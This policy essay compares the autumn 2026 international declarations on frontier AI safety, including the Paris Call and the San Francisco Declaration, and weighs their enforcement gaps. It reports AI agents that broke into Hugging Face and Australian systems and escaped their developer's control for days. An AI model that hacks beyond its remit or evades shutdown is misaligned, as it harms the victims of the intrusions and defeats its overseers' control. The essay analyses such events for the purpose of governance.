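The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes a post in which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore wants the benefits of AI, but that the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed the Call. Countries that buy their AI from abroad had good reason to make this public request, because it has almost no downside for them and may change what the larger powers think they can do unchallenged.

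Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders misunderstood the problem and that people are losing control of AI companies rather than of the technology. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on. He says the EU and the American government could instead enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, and he thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

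This is a serious objection to the third request. It is weaker against the second, because enforcing a hacking law requires knowing that a hack took place and whose agent did it. Australia could not have prosecuted anyone for the Medicare breach in the 83 days before it learned of it. Many such laws also require prosecutors to show intent, which is difficult when nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in.

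### The "globalist scheme"

The day after the Call appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. Trump was objecting to something the signatories do want, although the Call was more cautious than his phrase suggests. An institution that could verify anything important would have to inspect OpenAI, Google and their American competitors. Other countries would gain a say over an industry that the United States leads, and most would have little of their own to open to inspection in return.

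His administration has been much more willing to cooperate when it can set the terms or withdraw. It agreed on the incident channel with China in September, and by November, according to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models. Washington therefore objects to a body in which many other states could outvote it or inspect its companies, but not to all international cooperation on AI.

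On 20 September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met France's president, Emmanuel Macron, in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a group of French islands off Canada's Atlantic coast. Carney urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in ensuring "adequate regulation" of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He described all four countries as being at the forefront of AI, though this overstates Canada's position.

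Carney had also been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 and which has American and Chinese members. Its members put the board's standards, which are not legally binding, into their own national rules and review one another's progress. If Carney has the same arrangement in mind, a technology board could include rivals without legally binding them, which may be the only kind of board that either the United States or China would join.

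Financial standards, however, matter because nearly every country has a regulator that can examine a bank's books and shut the bank down. Few countries have a regulator with such powers over frontier AI developers, so a technology board might produce sensible standards that most of its members could not enforce.

Canadian minister Evan Solomon was cautious about his country's role in the international effort. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading it, he pointed to the country's planned rules for chatbots and its funding for LawZero.

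### A promise to the White House and a letter from scientists

Trump preferred to deal with the companies directly. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with him at the White House. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, while Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord includes Google, Meta and xAI, which did not join the Paris declaration six weeks later. An auditor inside OpenAI might also have spotted some of the warning signs that its managers missed in the spring. But no foreign government is a party to the accord, so none gains a right to be told what the auditors find. A company could pass its American audit while a Toronto hospital using its model learned nothing about the model's faults.

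In a letter of 13 October, Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 other scientists asked for models capable of hacking to stay offline by default. This request was narrower and easier to act on. The letter is not binding, but an inspector could check compliance fairly easily because a computer either has a route to the internet or does not, whereas a company can claim to have a "transparent safety protocol" whatever it does. The rule would also address a known cause of the summer's incidents, though governments would have to decide which models are capable of hacking.

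### Seven companies or ten?

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, some of them by video, to follow up on the talks that leaders and AI executives held at Évian in June. The participants included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, as well as Bessent and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a dpa-AFX news agency report. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

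Press reports differ on how many companies backed it. Executives from seven companies attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but ten companies signed the text. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten, citing a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

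There is similar confusion over how many governments signed. Six did: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the first supporters, perhaps because its prime minister was at the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, BetaKit notes, though the declaration remains open to them.

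### What did the Paris signatories promise?

The developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, create ways to interrupt them, and strengthen their own oversight. Governments promised to work out who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, and planned confidential channels through which employees could report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

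The signatories would agree on a common way to evaluate frontier models, using the existing network of safety institutes. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public place. They would also improve their early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and study whether this requires a new international mechanism.

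This agreement addresses the problem of rogue AI more directly than anything else governments signed that autumn. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed it, only four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It is more useful to ask whether its promises would have changed anything about that break-in.

The promise to be able to interrupt a model would probably have changed little, since OpenAI could already do that. The problem was that OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last version. A promise to stop every copy within an hour, tested unannounced once a year, would have been much harder to keep and much more reassuring.

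Early warnings might have helped more, since there were signs of trouble at OpenAI weeks before the attack. But the declaration concerns "serious" incidents, and a company can report only what it has understood. Confidential channels for employees could partly address these limits, because a worried engineer could use them without first persuading her manager.

Liability may matter most. If OpenAI knew it would have to pay for any harm its agents did to Services Australia or to Hugging Face's customers, it would have a strong financial reason to watch them. However, the governments promised only to clarify the law, and each would need its parliament to change it. Courts would also have to decide how a hospital in one country could collect from a company in another.

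The promise about outside testing is the most awkward, and it is weaker than it looks, at least for American companies. In September, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers because the American government had asked it to. Neither the American nor the British government signed the Paris Call. If the American government makes the same request again, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping a voluntary promise and obeying the government that regulates it.

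Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the declaration's content, but he says that voluntary standards have not worked before and that nobody is responsible for following up on this one. "If there is no teeth," he told Global News, "it will never work." The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

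Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the same month. Its prospectus acknowledges risks ranging from cyberattacks to systems escaping human control, according to an editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and action by regulators, while the Paris Call asks companies to disclose the same dangers to everyone else with no comparable penalty for omissions.

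The declaration could still be useful. A common format for test results would let a hospital or a small country compare models it could not test itself. It would also make it easier to notice when a company repeatedly left out the same result. Governments often write such standards into law after companies have got used to them, which tends to meet less resistance than legislating first.

### Protecting the supply chain

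Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's announcement, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), gives the date as 15 November, though some reports give 16 November. The partners were Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All nine belong to Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the United States started with the first five in December 2025.

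The San Francisco Declaration is about economic security. The signatories want to protect sensitive technology, such as chips, software and the knowledge to make them, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They worry about "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The danger the declaration describes comes from people who want the technology, not from loss of control over AI.

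Even so, it could help somewhat with defence against rogue AI. Better security at data centres makes it harder for criminals to steal and misuse a frontier model. A power company that hardens its network against foreign spies also makes it harder for an escaped agent to get in.

The declaration also proposes five working groups. Four would deal with policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, cooperation on supplies, and secure hubs for trade. Governments could use the fifth, on the security and resilience of AI, to plan joint countermeasures. So far the group has only a title, and the governments would have to decide whether its work includes escaped AI.

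### Who signed what

| Text | Who signed | Notable absentees | What it asks for | On loss of control | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France | Tests before deployment, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | AI must stay under human control | None |
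| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six American companies | Every other government; Microsoft | Internal controls and outside auditors | Depends on what the companies and auditors look for | Voluntary |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | More than 400 scientists | Governments and companies, which it addresses | Keep models that can hack offline by default | Would remove a common escape route | None |
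| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states, ten companies, four non-profits | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta, xAI | Common tests, public results, early warnings, ways to interrupt models | Names it in both testing and reporting | Voluntary; no timetable or penalties |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | United States and nine partners | China, Canada, France | Protection of chips, software and infrastructure; five working groups | Not its subject | Left to each country's own policies |

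No government had signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration by 16 November. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the September and Paris texts, which are about safety. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates signed the September text and the San Francisco Declaration, which is about supply chains. Washington expected the Netherlands to join the San Francisco Declaration, which would make it the first government to sign all three.

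This split matters for building a coalition because the United States is not in the group that discusses loss of control. The group it does belong to discusses theft. Finland and Canada can ask for independent tests of American models but cannot order them. The United States could, but it used its own gathering for a different purpose.

### Neither all democratic nor meant to be

All three texts that governments signed have at least one signatory that is not a democracy. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call, Bahrain signed the Paris Call, and Qatar and the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. The drafters do not seem to have made democracy a condition for signing.

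This makes sense for the two safety texts. Sharing an incident report with Bahrain doesn't require trusting it with a secret, and anyone can read a public list of test results. Restricting membership would only have made the request to the United States and China look weaker.

The San Francisco Declaration is harder to explain in the same way, because it concerns technology that the members want to keep from others. The Emirates' main attractions were money and electricity. During a visit by Trump in 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is as much power as Belfield expected a single frontier training run to need by 2030. If the partners finish it, a monarchy could host enough hardware to train one of the world's most capable models, which Bengio's restriction to democracies was meant to prevent.

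The Emirates' government has its own interest in safe AI, and an editorial in The National argues for rigorous tests and human control. But a government can want both and still use the campus's computers to monitor its citizens, so Washington's guarantees about how the campus operates will matter more than the declaration its owners signed in San Francisco.

None of the texts includes the most distinctive part of Bengio's plan in 2023, which was for several governments to pay independent laboratories to build defences. The evaluations in the Paris Call come closest, but LawZero, which signed that declaration, receives no money or task from it.

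### Why stop there?

European officials can argue that the EU's AI Act is already better than a declaration. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology policy, considers the Act sufficient. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion.

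Those enforcement powers go well beyond the Paris Call, which supports Spielkamp's advice to enforce existing laws. They may also help explain why no official EU representative was listed as attending Macron's meeting. Von der Leyen, who is Virkkunen's superior, nonetheless signed the September Call, which asks for more standards and perhaps a new institution, so the Commission evidently sees some use in going further.

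The Act gives the Commission power over companies that offer models in Europe, and it is sufficient only for that fairly modest purpose. Criminals who download a model will not report incidents, and a fine imposed two years later does nothing to protect a power station during an attack. The Act also has no programme for finding an escaped AI or repairing the damage it caused. Virkkunen could be right that Europe needs no more rules for developers, but she would be wrong to think that rules are enough.

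Britain and Japan had different reasons for caution. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise at the Paris meeting, and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so he may reach the governments that matter most, but this means waiting a year, and AI can change a great deal in six months. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges about assessing risks, and stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

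Each of these positions is defensible for the government that holds it. The United States has the companies, Europe has a law, Britain has the best testers, and Japan wants to keep its options open. Joint countermeasures suit none of them, because each would have to fund laboratories whose results it could not fully control, to defend against an attack that has not yet happened on the scale Bengio fears. A declaration is much easier to agree to, because a prime minister can sign one quickly without asking parliament for money or sharing secrets with another country.
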